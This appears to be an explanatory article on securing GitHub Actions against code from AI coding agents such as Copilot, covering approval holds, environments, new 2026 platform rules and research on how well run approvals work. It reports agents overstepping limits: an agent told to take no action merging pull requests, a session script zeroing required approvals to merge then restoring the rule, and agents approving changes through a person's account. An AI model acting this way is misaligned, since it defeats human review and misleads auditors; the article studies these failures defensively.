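Most of a project's tests may not need a secret. A team can run those on every pull request and run the rest only on code that somebody has accepted. *Granite* (2025), a paper on permissions in GitHub Actions, illustrates this separation with a workflow adapted from Active Admin, a framework for building administration pages. One job checks the formatting of text files on pull requests, and another builds the project only after a push.

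This workflow does the same for the storage tests. The commands and the environment's name are made up:

```yaml
name: CI

on:
  pull_request:
  push:
    branches: [main]

permissions:
  contents: read

jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: ./run-tests.sh quick

  cloud-test:
    if: github.event_name == 'push'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
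    environment: cloud-main
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: ./run-tests.sh cloud
        env:
          STORAGE_KEY: ${{ secrets.STORAGE_KEY }}
```

On a pull request, GitHub runs `test` with a read-only token and skips `cloud-test`. After a merge to `main`, it runs both. If the team also switches off the hold, the quick tests run on Copilot's pull requests without anyone's approval.

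The `if` line keeps the jobs apart in normal use, but Copilot could delete it in its pull request, so the team has to protect the key outside the workflow file. The team stores `STORAGE_KEY` only in the `cloud-main` environment and sets that environment to admit only the `main` branch. GitHub then withholds the key from a pull request run even if Copilot has rewritten the workflow. If the repository's ordinary secrets also contained the key, an edited workflow could use that copy.

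The `permissions` lines have the same weakness as the `if` line, because Copilot could edit them to give `test` a token with write access. Moving the key to an environment doesn't prevent this. Rules that require a reviewed pull request for every change to `main` would limit the damage, but code in the job might still alter other branches. Even with a read-only token, a malicious test in a private project could send the source code elsewhere.

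The split also delays the cloud tests until after the merge, so a team may find that `main` is broken and need another pull request to repair it. More worryingly, the dangerous storage helper would still run with the key if a reviewer had accepted it as sensible. The environment ensures that the code went through the team's merge process, but it doesn't make the code harmless. The team should therefore also limit the key to a bucket that contains only test files.

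### Asking for approval only when a job needs a secret

A team that needs the cloud result before merging can create a second environment for pull requests with a required reviewer, so that only `cloud-test` waits. This environment has to allow pull request runs, so its key should have fewer permissions than the one for `main`.

This can save a lot of time if the quick tests catch most failures. Suppose in the six-push example `test` takes 4 minutes and catches every failure in the first five pushes. The reviewer ignores `cloud-test` until the sixth push passes `test`, then approves it after 45 minutes, and it takes 12 minutes to run. The total is 81 minutes, compared with 342 when every run is held, and the reviewer approves only one job.

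The saving is much smaller if Copilot's session already catches those quick failures. The remaining failures would mostly be in `cloud-test`, and each attempt to fix one would need another approval. In that case, it might help more to give `cloud-test` a harmless key to an empty bucket and let it run on every push.

A required reviewer on an environment is usually a better control than a hold on the whole run, because someone has to review a job only when it is about to use the environment's credentials. The reviewer also sees which environment the job would use, which makes it easier to work out what the code could damage. But a required reviewer takes more work to set up and protects only the credentials that the team has moved into the environment.

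The choice depends mostly on what CI can reach:

| Repository | What to do with Copilot's runs | Where to keep credentials |
|---|---|---|
| A public library or documentation project with no secrets | Switch off the hold and use a read-only token | No credentials needed |
| A web service where only a few tests need a cloud key | Separate those tests, then switch off the hold | An environment for `main`, or a second one with a required reviewer |
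| A project that publishes packages | Test pull requests without secrets and publish only from the default branch | A protected environment for publishing |
| An older project with many shared secrets | Keep the hold and use the session checks to reduce failed pushes | Move secrets into environments gradually |
| A project that tests on machines inside a company network | Keep the hold, or move pull request tests to GitHub's runners | Environments help, but they don't block access to the network |

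In the second and third cases, the team should move the credentials before it turns off the hold. It can test the move by opening a pull request with an edited workflow that requests the key and reports only whether the value is empty. If the value isn't empty, a workflow edited by Copilot could get the key too.

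## New platform rules on who and what may start a run, June to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, GitHub changed its rules on which runs may start. Some changes needed no action from repository owners, but others do nothing until an administrator sets them up. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) observed that many of the protections GitHub shipped between March and July changed defaults instead of adding options. Houwing's *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (2026) warned that many of the past year's protections are opt-in for existing organizations.

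### Pull requests that a workflow opens

On 11 June, GitHub began allowing CI to run on pull requests from `github-actions[bot]` if someone with write access approves the run. A workflow acts under this name when it uses its `GITHUB_TOKEN`. It might open a pull request to update a translation file, or to propose code that an agent wrote in GitHub Agentic Workflows.

Until then, these pull requests got no CI because of an older rule against recursive runs. Suppose a workflow starts on every push, writes the current time into a file and pushes the change. Each push would start another run, and the loop would go on until somebody stopped it. GitHub prevents this by ignoring most events that a workflow causes with its `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The exceptions are `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, which a workflow can use to start another one on purpose.

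Opening a pull request was one of the events GitHub ignored, so the rule blocked useful tests along with the loops. If the repository had required checks, nobody could merge the pull request, because the checks never ran. If it had none, people could merge the change without noticing that it was untested.

Maintainers could work around this by closing and reopening the pull request themselves, or by giving the workflow a second credential that started CI without anyone's approval.

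Requiring approval also prevents runaway loops, because a person must approve every round. GitHub could therefore create the runs it used to suppress. The hold made tests possible on these pull requests, which had none before, whereas on Copilot's pull requests it delays tests that would otherwise start at once. GitHub gives the same security reason for both holds.

The change exposes secrets a little earlier. Before June, if an agentic workflow rewrote the storage helper, `cloud-test` couldn't run the new version until after the merge. Now, if a reviewer carelessly approves the run, the new helper can empty the bucket while the pull request is still open. The old rule only postponed this danger, because the merged helper would have run on `main` with the same key and without any earlier tests. A team that stored a second credential just to start CI can now delete it, which probably matters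 more than the protection it loses.

### What `actions/checkout` v7 refuses

On 18 June, GitHub released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard step that copies a repository's code onto the runner. The new version blocks fetching a fork's pull request code in the workflows where that code could most easily steal secrets. It checks the repository and reference that the workflow specifies. If they point to the fork, the pull request's latest commit or its trial merge, the step fails and the job normally stops.

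| What the workflow does | Does v7 stop it? |
|---|---|
| Checks out a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target` | Yes |
| Does the same under `workflow_run`, after a workflow that a pull request started | Yes |
| Does the same under another trigger, such as `issue_comment` | No |
| Fetches the fork's code with `git fetch` or `gh pr checkout` | No |
| Downloads and runs a file that a fork's run produced | No |
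| Checks out an unrelated third-party repository | No |
| Checks out a pull request from a branch in the same repository | No |

Version 7 would probably have stopped the SpotBugs theft, if that workflow fetched the attacker's code with the standard step. It wouldn't have helped Nx, where the attacker put commands in a pull request's title and the workflow didn't need to fetch any code. Ultralytics was similar. According to Houwing, its attackers put their commands in a branch name.

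The gap for branches in the same repository matters most for agents. Users on GitHub's forum had suggested using `pull_request_target` to start tests on Copilot's pull requests without approval. A team that follows this advice gets no error from v7, because Copilot's branch isn't in a fork.

Some workflows have a legitimate reason to fetch a fork's code with elevated access. GitHub gives the example of a test coverage report that needs packages from a private registry. A maintainer can allow this by adding the input `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` to the checkout step. GitHub chose the name so that people would notice it in code review. An outsider can't bypass the check by adding the input in a pull request, because `pull_request_target` uses the workflow from the default branch.

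GitHub also added the check to the older versions it supports. It had planned to do this on 16 July but moved the date, and Griffiths, who writes a developer newsletter, says it happened on 20 July. Workflows that use a major version tag, such as `actions/checkout@v4`, got the check automatically.

Workflows that name an exact version or commit did not get the check automatically. Naming a full commit is the standard defence against attacks like the one on `tj-actions`, in which an attacker replaces an action's code under an existing version name. Maintainers who took that precaution now have to update the step themselves, although Dependabot can propose the change. GitHub probably still got the order right, because a neglected repository is more likely to have a dangerous workflow that nobody will fix, and it now has the check if it uses a major version that GitHub still supports.

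Eight days after v7, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflow runs outsiders could influence would generally be able to read the default branch's cache but not change it. Previously, an attacker could use such a run to plant a file in the cache, and a trusted workflow might then restore the file and run it with production secrets. Houwing describes how this happened to Ultralytics in December 2024, when its release workflow restored a poisoned cache and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner.

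### Runs that GitHub judges potentially malicious

On 28 July, GitHub began holding a run in a public repository if it identifies the run as potentially malicious. Its other holds depend mainly on who or what triggered the run. This one can also hold a run that appears to come from the repository's owner, such as when an attacker uses stolen credentials to push a workflow, as in the Shai-Hulud attacks.

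Someone with write access has to review the run and approve it through an authenticated web session. GitHub doesn't explain why it requires a web session, but the obvious reason is to stop an attacker from approving runs with only a stolen token. A program can approve Copilot's held runs through the API, so an attacker who stole a token with enough permissions could approve them too. An attacker who has also taken over the owner's login could still approve a run in the browser.

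The condition also rules out scripts that approve every run, which some teams use for Copilot. The owner of the stolen token may be the best person to ask about the run, since she knows she didn't push the code and can replace her credentials.

How much protection this gives is unclear. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed its detection signals, its thresholds or how many harmless runs it expects to hold. This secrecy makes the check harder for attackers to evade, but they could still test workflows in their own public repositories to see which ones GitHub holds. Maintainers can't tell whether a held run has one weak warning sign or several strong ones.

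TechRepublic advises people approving runs to check who started the run, what changed in the workflow directory, which permissions the run requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code. It also recommends passing unclear cases to someone else instead of approving them to clear the queue. That is sensible, but many public repositories have only one maintainer, who has no other maintainer to pass them to.

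Attacks of this kind continued. In November, an attacker used stolen credentials to run malware in the workflows of more than 1,800 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), which doesn't mention whether GitHub held any other runs in that campaign.

An agent's pull request could also trigger this hold, even if the agent used a developer's credentials, but only if GitHub found something suspicious in the run. The storage helper probably wouldn't trigger it, because deleting files is normal for a test helper. Private repositories and self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server installations don't have this hold.

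### Workflow execution protections

GitHub's workflow execution protections let administrators specify who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. They entered public preview on 18 June and became generally available on 17 September.

Without the new rules, the workflow file in the triggering commit largely decides what runs, and Copilot can edit that file. Administrators keep the rules in the settings, outside the repository's files, and GitHub checks them before a run starts, so an agent can't remove a restriction by editing a workflow.

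An **actor rule** lists who may start workflows. The list can include individual users, everyone with a given repository role, GitHub Apps, Copilot and Dependabot. A team can therefore let a contributor push code but not start CI. It can also decide separately whether to allow an outside agent that connects through a GitHub App to start runs, which would otherwise start at once.

An **event rule** lists which events may start a workflow run, such as a push, a pull request or `workflow_dispatch`, which lets a person start a workflow by hand. Event rules and the rules on who may start a run are both allow lists, so GitHub blocks whatever the administrator leaves out. If a team lists its developers and Copilot but forgets Dependabot, the tests on its dependency updates would not run.

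In the preview, a rule applied to whole repositories. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that rules can now target single workflow files. His example is a team that limits `deploy.yml` to a named group and leaves its CI workflows open to every contributor. The September release also added an API for managing the rules and an insights page showing how GitHub has applied them.

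An administrator can set rules for one repository, an organization or a whole enterprise. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, she creates a ruleset under "Policies" in the GitHub Actions settings, adds the rules, and chooses whether to enforce them or run them in evaluate mode. In evaluate mode, GitHub records what the rules would have blocked but lets the runs go ahead. Smith notes that GitHub's documentation lists this mode as a feature of Enterprise Cloud, its plan for large companies, so a team on a cheaper plan may have to try its rules in a spare repository.

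### A policy for tests but not deployment

Suppose the team with the storage tests wants Copilot to start tests but never a deployment. The service is in a private repository on a plan that includes these protections. Its tests are in `ci.yml`, and `deploy.yml` puts a new version of the service online. The team could write three policies:

| Policy | Workflow files | Who may start them | Allowed events |
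|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | `ci.yml` | Copilot, Dependabot, and people with the Write, Maintain or Admin role | `pull_request`, `push` |
| Deployment | `deploy.yml` | People with the Maintain or Admin role | `workflow_dispatch` |
| Everything else | All other workflow files | People with the Write, Maintain or Admin role | The events those workflows normally use |

GitHub's rules can express the first two policies. Copilot is on the list of possible actors, and Smith's example limits one file while leaving others open. Neither GitHub nor Smith gives this exact combination, but it requires only features they describe.

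The third policy is less certain. It must cover every workflow file except the two already named, including files that don't exist yet. Otherwise, Copilot could add a file called `deploy-again.yml`, and the first two policies wouldn't apply to it. GitHub's rulesets let administrators exclude branches by pattern, so the conditions for workflow files may well work the same way, but the team should check this before relying on it. A rule that covers the whole repository but omits Copilot might also block `ci.yml`, depending on how GitHub combines overlapping policies.

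The larger problem is that a rule for `ci.yml` matches the file's name, regardless of its contents. Copilot could copy the deployment steps from `deploy.yml` into its pull request's version of `ci.yml`, and the policy would let Copilot start the edited workflow.

The rules can therefore stop Copilot from starting a particular workflow, but they can't by themselves stop it from deploying. To make the copied steps fail, the team also has to keep the deployment credential in an environment that admits only the default branch, as with the cloud key.

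Under the second policy, a maintainer starts each deployment by hand with `workflow_dispatch`. If `deploy.yml` instead started on every push to `main`, GitHub would presumably count a merge by a developer with only the Write role as that developer's push and block the deployment. The policy leaves out `workflow_run` because otherwise an edit to `deploy.yml` could make the workflow start automatically after tests that Copilot had triggered.

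A public project would need to add the Read role to the first policy. Outside contributors usually have only that role, so their pull requests would otherwise get no tests.

Before enforcing the policies, the team can use evaluate mode to see whether GitHub classifies the runs as expected. It could ask Copilot for a pull request that makes a copy of `deploy.yml` start on `pull_request`, then look for that attempt in the insights. The copy should only print a message, because evaluate mode won't stop it from running.

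### A standing rule and a click for each push

An administrator writes an actor rule once, before anyone has seen the code it will apply to, whereas a person who approves a run decides on one push and can read its code first.

A rule that lets Copilot start `ci.yml` allows the run whether the storage helper clears only memory or deletes files from the real bucket. A careful approver can allow the run in the first case and stop it in the second.

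A platform rule works at any hour and adds no delay. It also applies equally to every push, whereas a person who has just approved five runs may not read the sixth change closely.

Platform rules and human approval suit different decisions. A team can set a rule on whether Copilot may ever start a deployment, because that decision doesn't depend on the code in a particular pull request. But whether a new test helper is safe to run with a cloud key depends entirely on its code, so a rule based only on actors and events isn't enough to decide it.

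GitHub doesn't explain how the rules interact with the hold on Copilot's runs. Since it checks the rules before a workflow runs, the likely results are these:

| Is Copilot allowed to start the workflow? | Does the repository require approval for Copilot's runs? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The run waits for approval |
| Yes | No | The run starts at once |
| No | Yes or no | GitHub blocks the run, and approval can't start it |

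If this is right, adding Copilot to an actor rule doesn't remove the hold. The team in the example would also have to turn off the approval setting that GitHub introduced in March, or every test run would still wait for someone to approve it. If an administrator left Copilot off the list and expected a colleague to approve its runs, there would probably be no runs to approve.

The approval setting covers all of Copilot's workflows in a repository, while the new rules can treat workflow files differently. To hold back only its cloud tests, a team could turn off the approval setting, move `cloud-test` into its own file and set the rules so that only people can start it, by hand. Copilot's quick tests would start at once. When they passed, a developer would read the code and start the cloud tests on Copilot's branch, which has much the same effect as approving a held run. A required reviewer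 on the environment is probably simpler, though, because the job then waits on the pull request and nobody has to remember to start it.

None of this helps with agents that use people's credentials, because GitHub applies the developer's rules to them.

### The default block on `pull_request_target`

GitHub also used the new rules to restrict `pull_request_target`, the trigger behind the thefts from SpotBugs and Nx. It gave public repositories without an applicable event policy a default one that blocks the trigger. The change doesn't affect private or internal repositories, or GitHub Enterprise Server.

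The policy began in evaluate mode, which let workflows run but showed administrators which ones it would have blocked. GitHub planned to start enforcing it on 2 November, but that day announced a delay until 2 December without giving a reason.

GitHub also announced two trials, which it called brownouts, for 9 and 16 November. From 16:00 to 18:00 UTC on each day, it would enforce the block, then return to evaluate mode. A blocked workflow would appear as a failed run with an error message. That could alert maintainers who hadn't read the announcement, but only if somebody opened or updated a pull request during those hours, so maintainers of quiet projects could easily have missed the trials.

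A maintainer who still needs the trigger has to allow it explicitly. She can allow it for a single workflow file, which is much safer than allowing it for the whole repository, because a repository-wide permission would also cover dangerous workflows that somebody adds later.

The block also affects harmless workflows, such as those that only label outsiders' pull requests, which is the kind of task GitHub created the trigger for. The contributor would see a failed run, and the pull request would not get its label. If the workflow reports a required check, nobody can merge the pull request until the workflow reports that check. Switching to the ordinary `pull_request` trigger won't fix either case for forks, because those runs get only a read-only token.

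A rule that blocked only the workflows that fetch a pull request's code would have added little, because `actions/checkout` v7 already blocked most of them. A broader rule is useful because some attacks, like the one on Nx, don't depend on fetching code. Under the new default, Nx's maintainers would have had to allow the workflow file by name before it could run. They might have looked at it more closely, or they might have decided that a title check was obviously harmless and allowed it.

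The block removes a tempting way around the hold on agent pull requests, at least in public repositories. It applies to the event, so it covers pull requests from Copilot's branches as well as from forks. In a private repository, neither the default block nor v7 would stop a team from using `pull_request_target` to run Copilot's code with the repository's secrets and without anyone's approval.

GitHub doesn't appear to have confirmed that the block took effect on 2 December as planned, and nobody seems to have published a count of the workflows that failed then or during the November trials. A maintainer can check her repository by looking for failed `pull_request_target` runs since that date, or by reading the policy's insights. If the policy is still in evaluate mode, the workflows will have run with a warning.

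## What a run approval is worth: the evidence of 2026

Platform rules can't evaluate the code in a particular push, so the approver has to. How much protection this gives depends on whether the code stays idle until approval, whether the approver looks at it, whether the approver is a person, and whether the run uses the code that person saw. Research published in 2026 bears on all four of these points, though little of it looked at run approvals directly.

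### Does the hold stop code from running?

Requiring approval protects a workflow only until someone approves the run. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) studied workflows in which an AI agent automatically reviews outsiders' pull requests. They left out projects where a maintainer has to approve each run, because the maintainer can keep the agent from starting by refusing approval. If the agent never reads a pull request, an attacker can't use it to steal the agent's credentials, run up its owner's model bill or mislead its review.

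Approval removes all of this protection at once. Isbarov and colleagues write that approval "neither constrains the agent nor sanitizes the contribution", and the same is true of Copilot's runs. In the storage example, `cloud-test` gets the same key and deletes the same files whether the run waited three hours for approval or started immediately.

This conclusion follows from how GitHub works, and the researchers didn't test it experimentally. They gave no success rate for approval as a defence, which seems right because a refused run can do no harm and an approved run can do anything it could have done without the hold. A success rate would therefore measure the judgement of the people who approve runs.

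### Does the approver look?

Nobody seems to have published a study of how carefully people approve held runs, or how often they refuse. Farrag and Saber examined only what documentation says about this control. GitHub's records may not help much either. The example record in its API documentation includes the account that triggered the run but has no field for the account that approved it.

The nearest evidence comes from permission prompts. Coding agents often ask a developer for permission before running a command on her computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so neither figure proves that people are careless.

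An experiment in the 2026 post gives a better idea of how closely people look. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

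Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. Instead of asking the user, auto mode uses a model to choose which commands to block, and it blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

Other research makes the decline over a session believable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites findings that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, rather than growing trust in the agent. A developer waiting for test results has a similar reason to press "Approve and run workflows" without reading the code.

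The comparison is imperfect, however, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse from people who approve runs.

They should do better because they get fewer requests. Anthropic says a developer can face dozens or hundreds of its prompts a day. Even the 30 approvals in the earlier example of five Copilot pull requests would probably be spread over several days. The approver is also on the pull request's page, can easily open the changed files, and may be about to review them anyway. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider. A pull request is more like a plan than a single command. But people may reject a plan because they want a different feature, which is weak evidence that they would notice a danger.

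They may do worse because the danger is harder to see. Anthropic's testers had a plainly dangerous command in front of them, whereas the storage helper is a few lines in an ordinary test file, and the harm it can do depends on a key that doesn't appear in the diff. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a similar problem with the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Its 290 incident reports include 31 cases in which the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, and 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

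Even someone who reads the code may be looking for things other than defects. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft in which only 14% concerned defects, while about twice as many suggested improvements to the code. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions they let it take.

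The 13.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many dangerous runs approvers refuse. The real figure could be much higher on a small team that takes the hold seriously, or close to zero on a team that treats it as a nuisance. But the experiment does make it hard to assume that whoever approved a run has read the change.

### Is the approver a person?

Farrag and Saber classify run approval as a check that GitHub requires and a human performs, which is also how GitHub's documentation describes it. But GitHub can identify only the account that sends the approval, so an agent using a developer's account can also approve a run.

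This has already happened with merge approvals. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software for investment funds. Manji was its technical lead and ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each change.

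The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions, looking for the commands that approved or merged each pull request. The transcripts went back only to 14 September, but they covered the whole time the team worked under the approval rule.

When an engineer opened a pull request, one of Manji's agent sessions reviewed it, checked that the tests had passed, and approved it through Manji's account. GitHub recorded this as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. From 28 September, the account approved 86 pull requests, not counting those from a bot that updates dependencies, and an agent session submitted every one of these approvals. Sessions also carried out 262 of the account's 317 merges directly and set up another 24 to happen automatically.

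From 3 October, the team enforced the rule on its main branch without exceptions. All 263 merges there, again excluding the bot's, had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 of them (27%) were approved only by a session using Manji's account. To an auditor reading GitHub's records, these merges would look like two people checking each other's work.

Manji had decided to approve some of those 71 changes and asked a session to pass on the approvals, but left other decisions to the sessions and kept no record of which were which. The transcripts came only from Manji's computer, so they can't show whether agents submitted the two engineers' approvals. One engineer said that review agents read the code and drafted the reviews, and the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post.

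The study describes one company with three engineers, and its author directed the agents and chose which incidents to report, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. But it does show that a team can satisfy an approval rule every time and still have no record proving that a second person looked.

#### Approving a run from the command line

Manji measured merge approvals, not run approvals. Copilot's hold on workflow runs probably never applied to the pull requests Manji studied, because the agents pushed code through people's accounts. But if a colleague at such a company used Copilot, an agent session with the kind of credentials Manji describes could also approve Copilot's held runs.

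This would take a single API request. An agent that approved runs this way would have less evidence than Manji's sessions did. A script gave most of their approvals after confirming that the tests had passed, but a run has to be approved before its tests can start. A script that approved runs would therefore have to judge the code itself or approve everything.

GitHub requires a web session to approve potentially malicious runs. If it required one for Copilot's runs too, an agent couldn't approve them with a command, though presumably it still could if it can operate the developer's logged-in browser. Teams that now approve runs by script could turn off the hold instead, which would at least make their choice obvious. GitHub still couldn't tell whether the person approving a run in the browser had read anything.

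A team can also give its agents their own accounts and keep the approval credentials to itself, as Manji recommends. This is easier for runs than for merges, because approving a run on GitHub requires a separate Actions permission, which the team can withhold. An agent with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews, so for merges the team needs a rule that counts only people's approvals.

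Telling an agent not to approve anything is a much weaker safeguard. In August, Manji started an agent to do research and explicitly told it to take no action, but it merged two pull requests. An agent with an administrator's credentials can also avoid the need for approval by removing the rule that requires it. On 29 September, a script run by one of the sessions set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later.

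### Does the approval cover what will run?

Even a careful approval can fail if the code changes before the run starts. Some approval systems guard against this by recording a digest, a short fingerprint of the approved file, and checking that it still matches just before the run. But a run usually reads other files too, which the digest doesn't cover.

In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often commits change files that a run reads but leave the approved file unchanged. The study covered 20 public repositories, each with a file that somebody might be asked to approve, such as a deployment workflow, which relied on other files in the repository. Hossen identified the files each run was configured to read, then checked up to 500 past commits per repository for changes to those files. Of the 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file that the run reads. In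 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking its digest would not have detected the change.

These were ordinary commits, with no sign of an attack. To show what an attacker could do, Hossen edited local copies of two of the repositories. One edit let a deployed service write to a storage bucket it could previously only read. The other changed a single line, lowering the number of approvers required for a high-risk change from one to zero. Neither edit touched the approved file, so a check of its digest still passed.

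The 54.6% is a rough figure. Hossen chose repositories whose approved files rely on other files, and one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits. Without that repository, the share falls to 43.6%. In five of the repositories, the digest missed no commits.

#### Why GitHub's approval doesn't have this gap

GitHub has tied each run approval to a commit since 2021. A commit is a snapshot of every file in the repository, so Copilot can't change the storage helper without creating a new commit, whose run is also held for approval. Hossen's recommended fix for workflows that wait for a review is to run exactly the approved commit.

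The workflow still has to use that commit. If a job fetches a branch by name, it gets whatever is on the branch when the job starts, which could include something Copilot pushed after the approval. A commit also covers only what is in the repository. When the attacker altered `tj-actions/changed-files` in 2025, the projects that used it ran malicious code without any change to their own files. In March, GitHub (2026) announced a way to lock all of a workflow's actions to exact versions, including actions that other actions depend on. An approver could then see a change to any of them in the diff. Packages that the tests download would need their own lock file.

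The approver can also reopen the gap by checking only the workflow directory, which GitHub's instructions emphasise. Hossen notes that a review rule or an alert that watches only the approved file would also miss those 296 commits.

#### The price of tying approval to a commit

The drawback of approving a single commit is that the approval no longer applies once another commit is pushed. The table shows how three kinds of approval would apply to Hossen's 5,251 commits.

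| What the approval covers | Commits after which someone must approve again | Commits that change what the run reads without a new request |
|---|---|---|
| The approved file only | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run is configured to read | 542 | 0 |
| The whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

The middle option closes the gap in the repository's files and asks for approval on only about one commit in ten. Hossen proposes it for permissions that have to last through many changes, such as a standing rule that lets an agent run a deployment command. It would avoid far fewer approvals on Copilot's pull requests. A test suite reads most of the project's code, so nearly every push would change something on the list.

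Somebody also has to make the list, and an agent can't do it reliably. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to record the files needed for four tasks. Their records were complete in 59 of 62 runs, but two of Claude Code's records for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services, left out every Terraform file. A person couldn't have told from the form of those records that anything was missing.

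Requests for approval mount up when each new commit cancels the previous approval, as happened under Bashi AI's merge rule for protected branches. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals for this reason on 84 of the 332 pull requests that Manji counted. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with `main`. One engineer said that approving again after such an update took "close to zero effort" if the diff hadn't changed.

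That is reasonable when the diff is the same. But each routine request also gets the approver more used to clicking without reading, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. GitHub's rule prevents an old approval from covering new code from Copilot, but it may make the approver less likely to notice a problem in that code.

### An imperfect check or no secrets

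The hold is useful even if approvers aren't very good. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would still refuse about one dangerous run in seven. More importantly, the hold prevents unattended execution even if the approver never reads a line. If Copilot pushes the dangerous helper at midnight, the customers' files are safe at least until somebody arrives in the morning. If a colleague notices by then that Copilot has misunderstood the task and closes the pull request, nobody has to decide whether to approve the run, and the helper never gets the key.

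Critics can reply that a job without secrets can't expose them, however careless the approver is. This protection is just as good on the fiftieth push as on the first, even if the approver turns out to be an agent. When GitHub announced its plan to lock actions, it said it couldn't rely on the security posture of every maintainer to keep malicious code out. It is at least as hard to rely on every maintainer to pay attention on every push.

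But removing secrets takes work and can leave some tests unable to run. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off for agents on a developer's computer. It calls a sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

The critics are right about tests that need no credentials. For `cloud-test`, if the team can't supply a harmless key, somebody has to decide whether the code is safe to run. Anthropic says that even its own classifier doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If only that job waits for approval, the developer gets fewer requests and is more likely to read the helper before approving the run.
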